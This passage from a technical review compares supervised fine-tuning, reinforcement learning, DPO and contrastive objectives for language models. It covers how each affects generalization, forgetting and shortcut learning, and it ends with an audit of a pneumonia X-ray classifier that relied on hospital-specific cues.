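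Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT with suitable data can match or surpass RL. On most of their tests it did, although RL solved more five-card hands with Llama, 37 against 23 percent. The comparison favours SFT in some ways. Only SFT had a separate run with varied prompts. In Sokoban, RL brought Llama to just 43 percent even on familiar puzzles, which makes it a weak opponent. Most importantly, the written reasoning came from Qwen3-8B after RL had trained it on the same tasks. The SFT models were copying correct solutions that RL had helped to produce. (The varied prompts with answers alone do not have this problem, because the Sokoban answers came from a search program.)

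RL also did far better in Lin and colleagues' experiment than in Chu and colleagues', scoring 76 to 80 percent on the same card values instead of 15 percent. The studies used different models, and Lin and colleagues' models had already learned to write out their reasoning before RL began. Such differences can evidently matter more than the choice between SFT and RL.

### The number of answers and their source

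In a typical comparison, SFT and RL use the same prompts, but SFT trains on one answer per prompt while RL samples several. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tried to make the comparison fairer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks in other areas, such as science, planning and common sense. RL used GRPO with eight answers per prompt and raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

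For SFT, the researchers took answers either from the RL-trained model or from Qwen3-14B, a larger model. They first used one correct answer per prompt, and later matched the total number of answers used in RL, about 138,000.

| Source of the SFT answers | One correct answer per prompt | Number of answers matched to RL |
|---|---|---|
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
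| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |

SFT matched RL when it was trained on enough answers from the RL-trained model. With the mixed source, SFT scored slightly higher than RL (44.4 versus 43.8), but each score has a standard error of about 0.4 and comes from a single training run. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, SFT with the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5. These results are better evidence of a tie than of an advantage for SFT.

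Whether SFT ties with RL also depends on which model wrote the training answers. SFT on 138,000 answers from Qwen3-14B, the stronger model, still scored seven points below RL. The answers that let SFT match RL came from a model already trained with RL, so SFT reproduced the benefit of RL but still needed RL to produce its training data.

About 98,000 of the 138,000 answers were wrong, but two other models that checked samples of these classified the reasoning as mostly correct in 91 and 82 percent of them. Replacing about 10,000 wrong answers with new correct ones hardly changed the result. The 39,600 correct answers alone closed most of the gap. Repeating a smaller set of answers to use the same amount of computing worked less well, so the benefit came from having more distinct answers.

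Hou and colleagues attribute this to variety in solution methods. They used a language model to label the methods in each answer, such as parity arguments or substitution, and found 138 kinds. The RL-trained model's answers covered 101 of them with one answer per prompt and 132 with eight. They also trained a model without the answers that used rare methods. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, it used rare methods correctly 40 times, compared with 108 times for a model trained on the full range. This shows that the training answers influence which methods a model uses, but it is weaker evidence that rare methods account for the gain in average score.

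They also analyse a one-layer network mathematically. Each training question has $K$ valid methods, and each test question can be solved by only one of them. After one large training step, SFT has learned the common methods well, but if a method makes up less than $1/K$ of the training answers, the model's accuracy on test questions that need it is at most 50%. RL learns all the methods equally and solves nearly every test question. The RL result depends on the network starting out equally likely to use each method and on every method earning the same reward. A pretrained model is usually more likely to use some methods than others, and the policy gradient can widen that gap.

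### Leaving out the hardest questions

Unlike SFT, GRPO learns almost nothing from questions whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, propose that this unintended filtering explains much of RL's advantage in generalization. They studied vision-language models on two tasks, naming the object in a photograph and locating an object from a description.

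For each training question, the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model. They called the question easy if all eight were right, hard if all eight were wrong and medium otherwise. SFT on hard photographs alone raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7.1 points but lowered its accuracy on drawings and other artistic versions of the objects by 14.1 points. SFT on the same number of medium photographs raised accuracy by 7.3 points on ordinary photographs and by 1.4 points on the artistic versions.

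The researchers then compared GRPO with SFT on filtered data. The table gives the average accuracy on four tests with new kinds of images or descriptions.

| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, all questions | 56.5% | 57.6% |
| GRPO, all questions | 58.3% | 59.5% |
| SFT, medium questions only | 59.0% | 60.4% |
| SFT, easy and medium questions | 59.4% | 61.1% |

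(For the last figure the paper prints 62.1, but its four scores average 61.1.) Filtered SFT was also three to five times faster than GRPO, including the time needed to sort the questions. With the smaller model, GRPO still did best on both tests of locating objects, so the results varied more than the averages show.

Hard questions made up only 13.5 percent of the photograph data but produced the largest gradients. In the logistic regression, the conflict examples produced the largest gradients, and they moved the classifier towards the rule. If a model always uses a shortcut, Lu and colleagues' filter would class conflict examples as hard and discard them. Filtering is therefore likely to help when the hard questions are ambiguous or mislabelled, but to do harm when they are the only evidence against a shortcut. Lu and colleagues changed the style of the images and the phrasing of the descriptions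 but not the rule, so their experiments cannot show how the filter affects a model that relies on a shortcut.

### Staying close to the starting model

SFT destroyed the navigation model's ability to use relative directions. This is an example of *forgetting*, the loss of an earlier ability during training on something else. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under SFT and GRPO. They trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can, then tested the models on unrelated tasks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with RL kept more of their earlier abilities.

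Forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$ to the trained model $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

This measure is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. In a toy task with handwritten digits, a curve based on this measure alone accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had trained the network. In the language models, it accounted for 71 percent.

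The toy task also shows why RL tends to change the network less than SFT does. The network has to say whether a digit is even or odd, and any even digit counts as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the starting network answers "4" with probability 0.4, "8" with 0.1 and "9" with 0.5. RL can make every answer correct by eliminating "9" and keeping the other two in proportion, at 0.8 and 0.2. An SFT dataset might instead label all such pictures "8", which is equally correct but trains the network to stop answering "4". The KL divergence from the new network to the old one is 0.69 in the first case and 2.30 in the second.

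Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions and with right-or-wrong rewards, the policy gradient converges to whichever fully correct policy has the smallest such divergence. The proof measures divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above, but both directions predicted forgetting well in the toy task.

RL is *on-policy*, meaning that its answers come from the current model, and it also learns from wrong answers. To find out which of these differences from SFT matters, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on science questions with four methods:

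| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | Policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0 and no negative advantages: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Outside the model | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO, a contrastive loss related to DPO: more forgetting |

The source of the answers mattered, but using wrong answers made little difference. Two further results suggest the loss does not have to be a policy gradient. In the toy task, SFT on answers from an RL-trained network gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as RL. SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the starting network did better than RL.

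Lai and colleagues, whose work Shenfeld and colleagues discuss, also found that RL forgets less, but they attribute this to its training on wrong answers. The four-way comparison is evidence against that explanation, although it covers only one task. In theory, RL tends to concentrate on one kind of good answer while SFT spreads over all of them, so one might expect RL to forget more. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) tested this in simulations with bell curves. RL forgot more than SFT when the starting distribution had a single peak, but less when it had several, which the paper argues is more like a language model.

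Closeness to the starting model does not seem to be all that matters. Lin and colleagues tried two penalties for moving away from that model during SFT. Both helped with changed instructions, but less than varied prompts did, and they could slightly lower accuracy on familiar tasks.

Staying close to the starting model helps on changed tests only if that model already does the right thing. The bias that preserved the navigation model's knowledge of relative directions can also preserve a shortcut. Suppose a model uses the rule with probability 0.1 and a shortcut with probability 0.6, and only these two always earn the full reward in training. The fully rewarded policy closest to the starting model keeps the two in proportion, so it uses the rule one time in seven. The plain policy gradient would favour the shortcut even more, as it did at first in the three-strategy example.

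### Answer forms and modalities

None of these studies directly tests whether SFT or RL transfers better between text and images. Chu and colleagues trained and tested the text and image versions of their card game separately, so no model that learned the game from text had to play it from pictures. Ye and colleagues came closer with a geometry experiment in which some of the gain from training with text descriptions carried over to real diagrams, but they compared kinds of input, not training objectives.

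Hou and colleagues' results offer indirect evidence about the effect of changing the answer format. Their training problems asked for a final answer in a box, while many of their tests were multiple-choice. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, so guessing should score about 10 percent. The model trained with RL scored 45.7 percent, but the one trained with SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per prompt scored 1.1 percent. A model that reasoned badly but always picked an option would score much higher than that, so the marking program probably couldn't find a readable answer in most of the SFT model's replies.

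This affects the averages too. With one answer per prompt from the RL-trained model, SFT averaged 5.1 points below RL across the twelve benchmarks. Without MMLU-Pro and its extension MMLU-Pro+, the gap shrinks to 1.6 points (44.7 for RL and 43.2 for SFT). Some of what looks like better reasoning after RL may therefore be that RL better preserves the ability to answer in the requested form. Extra SFT data may have closed the gap partly by restoring that ability.

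A direct test would ask the same questions in both forms, such as the open and multiple-choice versions of the card puzzle. Lu and colleagues scored their models' reasoning only on multiple-choice questions, so their results do not allow this comparison.

### Separating the loss from the data

The studies disagree partly because they changed different things in the test and held different things equal in training.

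| Study | What changed in the test | What the researchers matched | Which method did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Card values, names of directions, card colours, cities | Starting model and computing | RL |
| Lin and colleagues | Card values, names of commands, harder puzzles | Base models and tasks, but not the variety of prompts | SFT with varied prompts and reasoning, on most tests |
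| Hou and colleagues | Subject, from mathematics to other fields | Prompts and number of answers | About equal with answers from the RL-trained model; RL with answers from Qwen3-14B |
| Lu and colleagues | Style of images, phrasing of descriptions | Starting model and original set of questions | SFT without hard questions, on average |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Return to unrelated earlier tasks | Prompts and accuracy on the new task | RL; equal when SFT copied an RL-trained model |

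Data variety has the clearest effect on shortcuts. Lin and colleagues varied the Sokoban commands in the prompts without changing the loss, the model or the search program that supplied the moves. This was enough to stop the model from using the old commands.

The source of the training answers also matters when the loss stays the same. Hou and colleagues found a seven-point difference in results between two sources with equal numbers of answers, and Shenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern for forgetting. Neither study tested whether the model followed a newly stated rule, so they do not show that on-policy answers make shortcut learning less likely.

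The loss itself is the least supported explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues came closest to isolating its effect. They added or removed wrong answers while keeping the source of the answers fixed, and saw little difference in forgetting. A comparable experiment on changed rules would give SFT and RL the same varied prompts and starting model, and let SFT learn from the current model's own correct answers. Chu and colleagues' result is good evidence that their RL procedure as a whole preserved more than their SFT procedure did, but it cannot show that the policy-gradient loss was responsible.

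## Comparisons of contrastive objectives and policy-gradient training

Changing the loss usually changes the training answers as well, which makes it hard to compare contrastive losses with policy gradients, just as it does SFT with RL. A fair test in the card game would start with one model, sample its answers to hands in which the king is always worth 10, and mark them with a program. One copy of the model would then train with DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers, and another with GRPO on the same kind of marks, using the same amount of computing. Both copies would be tested on conflict examples, in which the king is worth 13, and on new formats such as pictures or multiple-choice questions.

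None of the studies below does all of this. Most compare whole training recipes, which can differ in their loss, in where the answers come from and in what decides which answers are better:

| Recipe | Loss | Answers | What decides which answers are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Contrastive | Fixed before training | People's choices |
| Online DPO | Contrastive | Sampled from the model | A learned reward model |
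| PPO or GRPO with a reward model | Policy gradient | Sampled during training | A learned reward model |
| GRPO with a checker | Policy gradient | Sampled during training | A program |

### Planted cues under DPO and supervised fine-tuning

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted misleading patterns in training data and compared SFT with two preference losses, DPO and KTO. KTO is related to DPO but needs only a good or bad label for each answer, rather than a pair of answers. The study did not include policy-gradient training, so it covers only the contrastive half of the ideal test.

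The researchers trained three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on nine datasets. They planted a pattern in either 10 or 90 percent of each dataset. In one mathematics dataset, for instance, all the affected problems had answers between 1 and 5. A problem about baseball cards ended with an instruction to divide the result by 20 so that its answer fell in that range. The table shows average accuracy across the three models, first with the pattern in 10 percent of the data and then in 90 percent.

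| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: right answers contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7% | 77.5 → 78.1% | 80.2 → 80.7% |
| Mathematics: right answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3% | 78.7 → 77.9% | 80.0 → 75.1% |
| Questions about a document: right answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3% | 31.1 → 30.2% | 30.4 → 31.7% |
| Questions about a document: the chosen reply is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8% | 30.9 → 28.4% | 30.7 → 20.0% |
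| Questions about a document: answers come from the last 70% of the text | 43.9 → 32.0% | 30.5 → 30.1% | 30.2 → 29.0% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the preference losses do better in mathematics and SFT does better on questions about documents. But most of those gaps already exist when the pattern affects only 10 percent of the data, so they are weak evidence of how each loss responds to a cue. The change in score as that share rises from 10 to 90 percent is a better measure. DPO was the most stable by this measure, losing at most about three points on any of the nine datasets, while SFT lost 36 points when most of its training replies were "no answer".

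DPO may have been stable because it changed the models less. It made one pass through the data, whereas SFT made three, at a learning rate almost seven times as high. A model that hardly changes will not learn a new shortcut or much else. The published results leave out the models' scores before either kind of training, which would help to test this explanation.

Accuracy is also a poor test for some of these cues. A model that adds a needless date to every reply can still answer every question correctly. Accuracy is a better test for the restricted-range cue, since most ordinary problems have answers outside that range. But SFT accuracy on that test improved by ten points when the pattern became more common, which would be unexpected if a stronger cue simply produced a stronger shortcut.

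### Two ways to compute a reward

A model trained with DPO can also rank answers, because the loss treats $\beta g_\theta(y)$, the scaled change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training, as that answer's reward. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares this *implicit* reward model with the *explicit* reward models that PPO normally uses. An explicit reward model takes the representation $h$ that the network forms after reading the prompt and answer, and multiplies it by a list of weights $u$ to get a score.

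Both kinds can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same pairwise loss. Any difference in what they learn must then come from how they compute the reward.

Suppose a single training pair prefers "Yes" to "No", and the test asks for a ranking of "Sure" and "Never". If the network's representations stay fixed, one training step changes an explicit model's reward for a new answer by

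$$\Delta r = \eta\,g\,\langle h_{\text{new}},\,h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}}\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is large when the model ranks the training pair badly. Let "Yes" have the representation (1, 0), "No" (−1, 0), "Sure" (0.8, 0.6) and "Never" (−0.8, 0.6). With $\eta=1$ and $g=0.5$, the reward for "Sure" rises by 0.8 and the reward for "Never" falls by 0.8. The explicit model ranks the new words correctly because their representations resemble those of the old ones.

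An implicit model computes each token's probability from a separate set of weights. Training on the pair changes the weights for "Yes" and "No" but not those for "Sure" and "Never". The probabilities of the new words still shift, because all probabilities must add up to one, but they shift by the same factor. Neither new word therefore becomes more likely than the other, however long the model trains.

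Razin and colleagues prove this for one-token answers and fixed representations, assuming that both models can fit the training pairs. The implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50 percent. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly at least the pairs that the max-margin classifier for the training representations would, so its success depends on how well the pretrained network has organised meanings.

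With longer answers, the implicit reward model can perform worse than chance. Each word has its own context, so the shifts in probability no longer have to cancel. If paraphrases of the chosen and rejected answers share few words with the originals, a training step can lower the reward of the chosen answer's paraphrase and raise the reward of the rejected answer's paraphrase.

In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed. They trained four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement, as both explicit and implicit reward models. Both kinds ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models scored 100 percent, but the implicit models scored about 2 percent, which means their preference reversed almost completely when the wording changed.

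The gap was smaller on real preference data. The researchers trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons between chatbot replies, or RewardMATH, a set of right and wrong solutions to math problems.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Replies paraphrased, or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
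| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another set of mathematics problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The paraphrases and translations keep an answer's meaning but change its wording, so they directly test transfer to new formats. The explicit models did better on them, though they also lost almost nine points. After training on chat, however, the implicit models were ten points better at judging mathematics and code. Because of this result, which Razin and colleagues do not explain, we cannot conclude that implicit reward models transfer worse in general.

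An implicit model can learn to judge answers without learning to write them, which is evidence against the rival explanation that its task is harder because it must learn to do both. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are much easier to check than to find. The implicit models could not write a single correct route, but they judged 99.3 percent of new pairs of routes correctly, compared with 98.0 percent for the explicit models.

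These findings concern the source of the reward. Both kinds of model train on a contrastive loss, so the loss cannot explain the difference between them. Razin and colleagues also studied rankings, and did not test whether a model trained with DPO writes answers that depend more on surface wording than a PPO-trained model's answers do.

### How a policy inherits a reward model's shortcut

An explicit reward model that is robust to paraphrase can still rely on other superficial cues. If the people who labeled the training pairs tended to prefer answers with bulleted lists, the reward model may score answers with lists higher, and a policy gradient will then train the policy to produce them.

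Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a right answer and an extra 0.5 for a list. In a group of four answers, GRPO would compute these advantages:

| Answer | Learned reward | Advantage | Checker's reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with a list | 1.5 | +1.34 | 1 | +1 |
| Right, no list | 1.0 | +0.45 | 1 | +1 |
| Wrong, with a list | 0.5 | −0.45 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong, no list | 0 | −1.34 | 0 | −1 |

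With the learned reward, answers with lists have an average advantage of 0.45, half the average for correct answers. With a checker, the average advantage of answers with lists is zero. If the bonus for lists were larger than 1, a wrong answer with a list would score higher than a correct answer without one. Sampling fresh answers does not correct the error, because the same reward model scores them all.

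The reward model's loss has the same form as DPO's, so training it on ties should shrink this bonus in the same way. A checker avoids the problem altogether but does not remove shortcuts that the prompts allow, such as always counting the king as 10.

### DPO and PPO from one starting model

According to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a paper on why reinforcement learning helps in fine-tuning, earlier comparisons such as Xu et al. (2024) consistently favoured training with a reward model and sampled answers over DPO. More recent results are less uniform.

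Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, come fairly close to the ideal test. They trained copies of one supervised version of LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO (which adds a contrastive term to the SFT loss). All the methods used the same mixture of general instructions and safety examples, and PPO's reward model was trained on the same preferences. They then tested the models on familiar and unfamiliar datasets, but did not plant any cues.

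The clearest differences were in safety. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests that it should have refused.

| Method | Familiar requests | BeaverTails (unfamiliar) | DataAdvisor (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best of 16 answers | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
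| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

Models trained with PPO and DPO both generalised to unfamiliar requests, and neither was better on both sets. Models trained with KTO and ORPO did nearly as well on familiar requests but much worse on unfamiliar ones. The three contrastive methods differed more from each other than DPO did from PPO, so "contrastive" is too broad a category to predict how well a model will generalise here.

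The "best of 16" row shows the result of sampling 16 answers from the starting model, without further training, and keeping the one that PPO's reward model scores highest. On DataAdvisor, this hardly reduced failures, while PPO with the same reward model almost eliminated them. The starting model probably refused so rarely that many groups of 16 answers contained no refusals. PPO could reinforce the occasional refusal across many prompts until refusals became common.

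A model could also achieve these low rates with the shortcut of refusing any request that contains alarming words. Models trained with PPO and DPO refused about 2 percent or less of harmless requests at the same sampling temperature, so they were not refusing indiscriminately. But those requests were mostly ordinary instructions rather than conflict examples, which would be harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

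The results for answer length are more directly relevant to shortcuts because the instruction data generally favoured longer answers. Models trained with DPO and KTO often became less concise than the starting model, whereas the PPO model became more concise. An earlier PPO model, trained without the safety examples, had learned the preference for longer answers. Janiak and colleagues suggest that adding the safety examples weakened this cue for PPO. If so, the result depends on the data as well as the method.

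DPO and KTO maintained factual accuracy best on unfamiliar data, although the gaps between methods were often only a few points. A larger language model judged the answers and agreed with human raters on 78 percent of factual judgements and 63 percent of judgements about conciseness. The penalty for moving away from the starting model also differed in strength, with $\beta$ set to 0.4 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO, which in theory is enough to give the two methods different optimal solutions.

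### When DPO and reinforcement learning have the same solution

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same problem that reinforcement learning with a reward model tries to solve, so it isn't obvious why the two should ever give different results. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that they have the same set of best solutions if the reward models can express the same reward functions as the policies, training finds an exact optimum, and the network can represent the best unrestricted policies.

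Every policy defines a reward function through its log-probabilities. If reward functions and policies match one to one, fitting a reward function and then finding its optimal policy gives the same policy that DPO finds directly. Sampling more answers adds no information about what people prefer.

We can learn little about shortcuts from this, because it describes the set of best solutions but not which of them training will reach. InfoNCE also leaves this open, since encoders that keep a feature and encoders that lose it can have equally low loss. Razin and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model that both fit their training pairs perfectly but ranked paraphrases in opposite ways.

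Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also depends on the reference model. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}+\frac{r(y_w)-r(y_l)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer 20 times the probability of the chosen one, so the first term on the right is −3. If the rewards differ by 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the second term is 2. The total is −1, so even the optimal policy gives the rejected answer 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one. If the rejected answer comes from a shortcut the model already relies on heavily, training can reduce that reliance and still leave the shortcut's answer more likely. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 would make the total +1, and the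 chosen answer would then be more likely.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods optimise different objectives in such cases, which seems too strong. The derivation of DPO holds whichever answer the optimal policy makes more likely, so with enough data that follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO's loss is lowest at that same policy. Their condition is better understood as describing when the shared solution agrees with people's preferences.

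They also point out that DPO's gradient shrinks as the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's rises above its value in the reference model, even if the chosen answer is still less likely. Training may therefore slow down before the chosen answer becomes the more likely one.

### Sampled answers with the loss unchanged

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also tested the effect of changing the training answers while keeping the DPO loss the same. The models summarised online posts, and another language model, GPT-4o, compared each summary with one written by a person. Standard DPO used an existing set of human choices. For online DPO, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post before training, a reward model trained on the same human choices ranked them, and the best and worst formed a pair. Both versions used the same settings and number of training steps.

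With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, standard DPO won 49.7 percent of comparisons and online DPO won 56.1 percent. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 54.9 and 60.8 percent. A second pass through the fixed pairs raised the smaller model's score only to 52.2 percent, so extra training does not explain online DPO's gain.

The result shows that a contrastive loss can benefit from sampled answers without becoming a policy gradient. It does not isolate the effect of sampling, because an explicit reward model's rankings also replaced people's choices as the labels. Choosing the best and worst of 25 summaries may also produce clearer contrasts than the original pairs did. A cleaner comparison would use the same reward model to label the fixed pairs.

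The paper's explanation is that judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so a fairly simple reward model can fit the preferences. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are optimal for simple reward models, which takes less data than searching all policies. This may explain the better summaries, but it doesn't guarantee that the model avoids shortcuts. "Longer is better" is also a simple reward model, and if it fits people's choices well, a bias towards simplicity would favour it.

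### A contrastive loss on the model's own answers

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) reports the reverse experiment, which keeps GRPO's sampled answers and checker but changes the loss. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO gives all the right answers in a group the same weight, however well the model already separates each one from the wrong answers. The paper's method, ConSPO, instead uses a loss like InfoNCE, in which each right answer is the positive and the group's wrong answers are the negatives. Each answer's score is its average log-probability per token.

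A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 40.0 percent on seven mathematics benchmarks when trained with GRPO and 44.4 percent with ConSPO. Replacing only ConSPO's InfoNCE-like loss with GRPO's difference between the average scores of right and wrong answers lowered its average to 42.7 percent. This is the most direct test of the loss in these studies, because the source of the answers and the checker stayed the same.

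The reason for the 1.7-point difference is less clear. ConSPO is meant to give more weight to right answers that the model barely separates from wrong ones, but its temperature of 10 makes this effect very weak. With four wrong answers, a right answer that scores the same as they do gets a weight of 0.80. One that scores 0.5 higher, a large gap for an average log-probability per token, gets 0.79.

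The number of wrong answers matters much more. In a group of eight, the right answers get a combined weight of about 0.88 if only one is right and 0.50 if seven are. GRPO gives them 0.33 in both cases. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving hard problems more weight.

The benchmarks contain no conflict examples, so they cannot show whether the new loss favours the rule over a shortcut. ConSPO also discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, so it, like GRPO, cannot correct a model that always uses the same shortcut.

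### Contrastive scores as rewards

A contrastive comparison can also supply the reward for a policy gradient. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, trained language models this way to encode text for tasks such as search. The model writes a short explanation of a text, and the average of its internal representations over the text and explanation serves as the text's representation. An explanation of a relevant document earns more reward if it brings that document's representation closer to the query's than the representations of irrelevant documents are. A version of GRPO reinforces the explanations that earn more reward.

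For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same four models directly with InfoNCE. The table shows average scores on 56 representation tasks, and then on six general tasks such as arithmetic, factual questions and programming.

| Model | Representation: untrained | InfoNCE | GRACE | General: untrained | InfoNCE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.3 | 43.2 | 45.5 | 40.7 | 8.4 | 41.1 |
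| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.3 | 47.4 | 48.5 | 28.9 | 8.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.1 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 51.4 | 8.4 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.5 | 54.3 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 8.5 | 61.1 |

After InfoNCE training, every model scored zero on five of the six general tasks. One of those five is a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 25 percent, so the models had probably stopped producing readable answers. This is unsurprising because InfoNCE trains only the representations and does nothing to maintain the model's ability to write coherent text. GRACE trains the model on text that it writes itself, which keeps this ability in use.

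The experiment is therefore good evidence that GRACE prevents a severe kind of forgetting, but weak evidence about policy gradients in general. Sun and colleagues did not try InfoNCE with a penalty for diverging from the starting model, or with some ordinary text prediction mixed into the training, and either might have preserved the models' ability to write.

Another possible cause of GRACE's lead of 1.1 to 2.6 points on the representation tasks is that its models write an explanation first. Asking the untrained models to do this raised their scores by 1.4 to 2.6 points, and the InfoNCE models might have gained as much.

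*CLIPO* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a contrastive term to the usual reward for a correct answer, to discourage faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. A small extra layer turns each sampled answer into a representation. CLIPO then compares each right answer with another right answer from the same group and treats the remaining answers as negatives. The less similar the two right answers are relative to the negatives, the more reward CLIPO deducts, up to half a point out of 1.

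Adding CLIPO to GRPO helped most on altered problems. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K gained 0.2 points on the GSM8K test and 3.4 points on the benchmark's hardest variant, from 50.8 to 54.2 percent. A larger model trained on competition problems gained 2.4 points on the simple version of Math-Perturb, a set of altered problems, and 1.1 points on the hard version.

The hard version is more relevant here because it changes problems so that the original solution method no longer works. A model that applies the familiar method anyway will fail, so these problems are close to conflict examples. CLIPO's effect on them was inconsistent. When Cui and colleagues added it to three other policy-gradient methods, scores on the hard version changed by −0.7, −0.1 and +1.6 points, while scores on the simple version rose with all three.

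CLIPO assumes that sound solutions resemble one another and that errors are scattered. This is plausible for slips in arithmetic, but a shortcut is a systematic error. If most of the right answers in a group come from the same shortcut, they will also resemble one another, and an answer that uses the rule may be the outlier. The contrastive reward would then favour the shortcut, unless the training problems include enough conflict examples to make the shortcut's answers wrong.

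## Observations of shortcuts in trained and deployed systems

Auditors can show that a finished system uses a cue, and roughly how often, by changing the cue and checking whether the answer changes. They can seldom tell whether the training objective is responsible, because systems trained with different losses usually also differ in data, size and earlier training, and developers rarely train a second copy that differs only in the loss. The clearest evidence comes from audits that retrain one system on altered data or compare successive versions of it.

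### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained image networks with a cross-entropy loss on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or from both. They used another 3,807 X-rays, from Indiana, only for testing. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2 percent were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent of the NIH images and 1.0 percent of the Indiana images. Mount Sinai had sicker patients, and its positive labels also included cases in which a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

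The table gives each network's *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

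The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the mixed test, but on X-rays from a single hospital it did about as well as the network trained only on that hospital. It probably scored high on the mixed test by telling the hospitals apart. About 91 percent of the pneumonia cases in the mixed data were from Mount Sinai, compared with 20 percent of the other images. Using only the hospital to rank the images, with every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, gives an AUC of 0.861.

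Another network, trained to identify the hospital, did so correctly for more than 99.9 percent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital, perhaps because of differences in scanning or image compression. Information about the hospital was therefore available to the pneumonia networks. To find out whether they used it, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5 percent of patients overall had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

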